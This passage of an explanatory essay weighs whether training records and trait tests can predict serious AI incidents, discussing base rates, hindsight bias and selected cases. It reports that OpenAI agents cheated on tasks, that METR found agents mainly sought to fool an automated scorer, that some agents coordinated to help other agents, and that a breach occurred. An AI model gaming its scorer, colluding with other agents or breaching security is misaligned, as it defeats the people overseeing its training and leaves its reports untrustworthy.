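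Even a good test would raise many false alarms about something so rare. If 2 models in 100 would do something this serious, and a test flags 90% of them and 10% of the others, it would flag about 12 of the 100, of which about two would be dangerous. A flag might still justify closer monitoring, but it would be a poor reason to cancel a release.

OpenAI's training records fall between a trait score and a record of the serious failure itself. In them, agents that couldn't complete a task in the intended way showed milder versions of the same conduct in similar surroundings. The records support counting minor misconduct in settings close to the intended use. They are much weaker evidence for a general honesty or safety score, which would have to predict the same behaviour from less similar tasks.

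It is also hard to say which trait an evaluator should have chosen to measure beforehand, because dishonesty, persistence and loyalty to other agents all fit the incident in hindsight. OpenAI says the agents were looking for solutions to their tasks, but METR thinks they mainly wanted to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could fool it. When METR used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of other attempts. Some also wanted to help other agents, and took part in experiments that could ruin their own chances of success.

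### Hindsight and selected cases

OpenAI's reviewers knew what they were looking for when they searched millions of training and evaluation records, so the warning signs look clearer now than they would have in May. To find out how well a rise in cheating predicts a serious incident, researchers would also need to count the training runs in which cheating rose and no serious incident followed.

METR's investigation can't provide that count because its transcripts came from agents connected with the attack or the message board. The agreed scope did not include whether the incident was part of a broader pattern or how the behaviour arose in training. METR also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved, to analyse the transcripts. METR warns that the model made mistakes and might have misled the investigators without their noticing.

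OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI developed this monitoring with knowledge of the incident. A fairer test would use an unfamiliar incident and count how many harmless runs the monitor stopped.

Both cases come from the same developer, occurred within a few months of each other, and involve models designed to persist, so they are hardly independent evidence about AI models in general. They are also public because something went wrong. Developers have little reason to report that a model entered new conditions and behaved as its record or test scores predicted, so a collection of such incidents will make both kinds of predictor look worse than they are.
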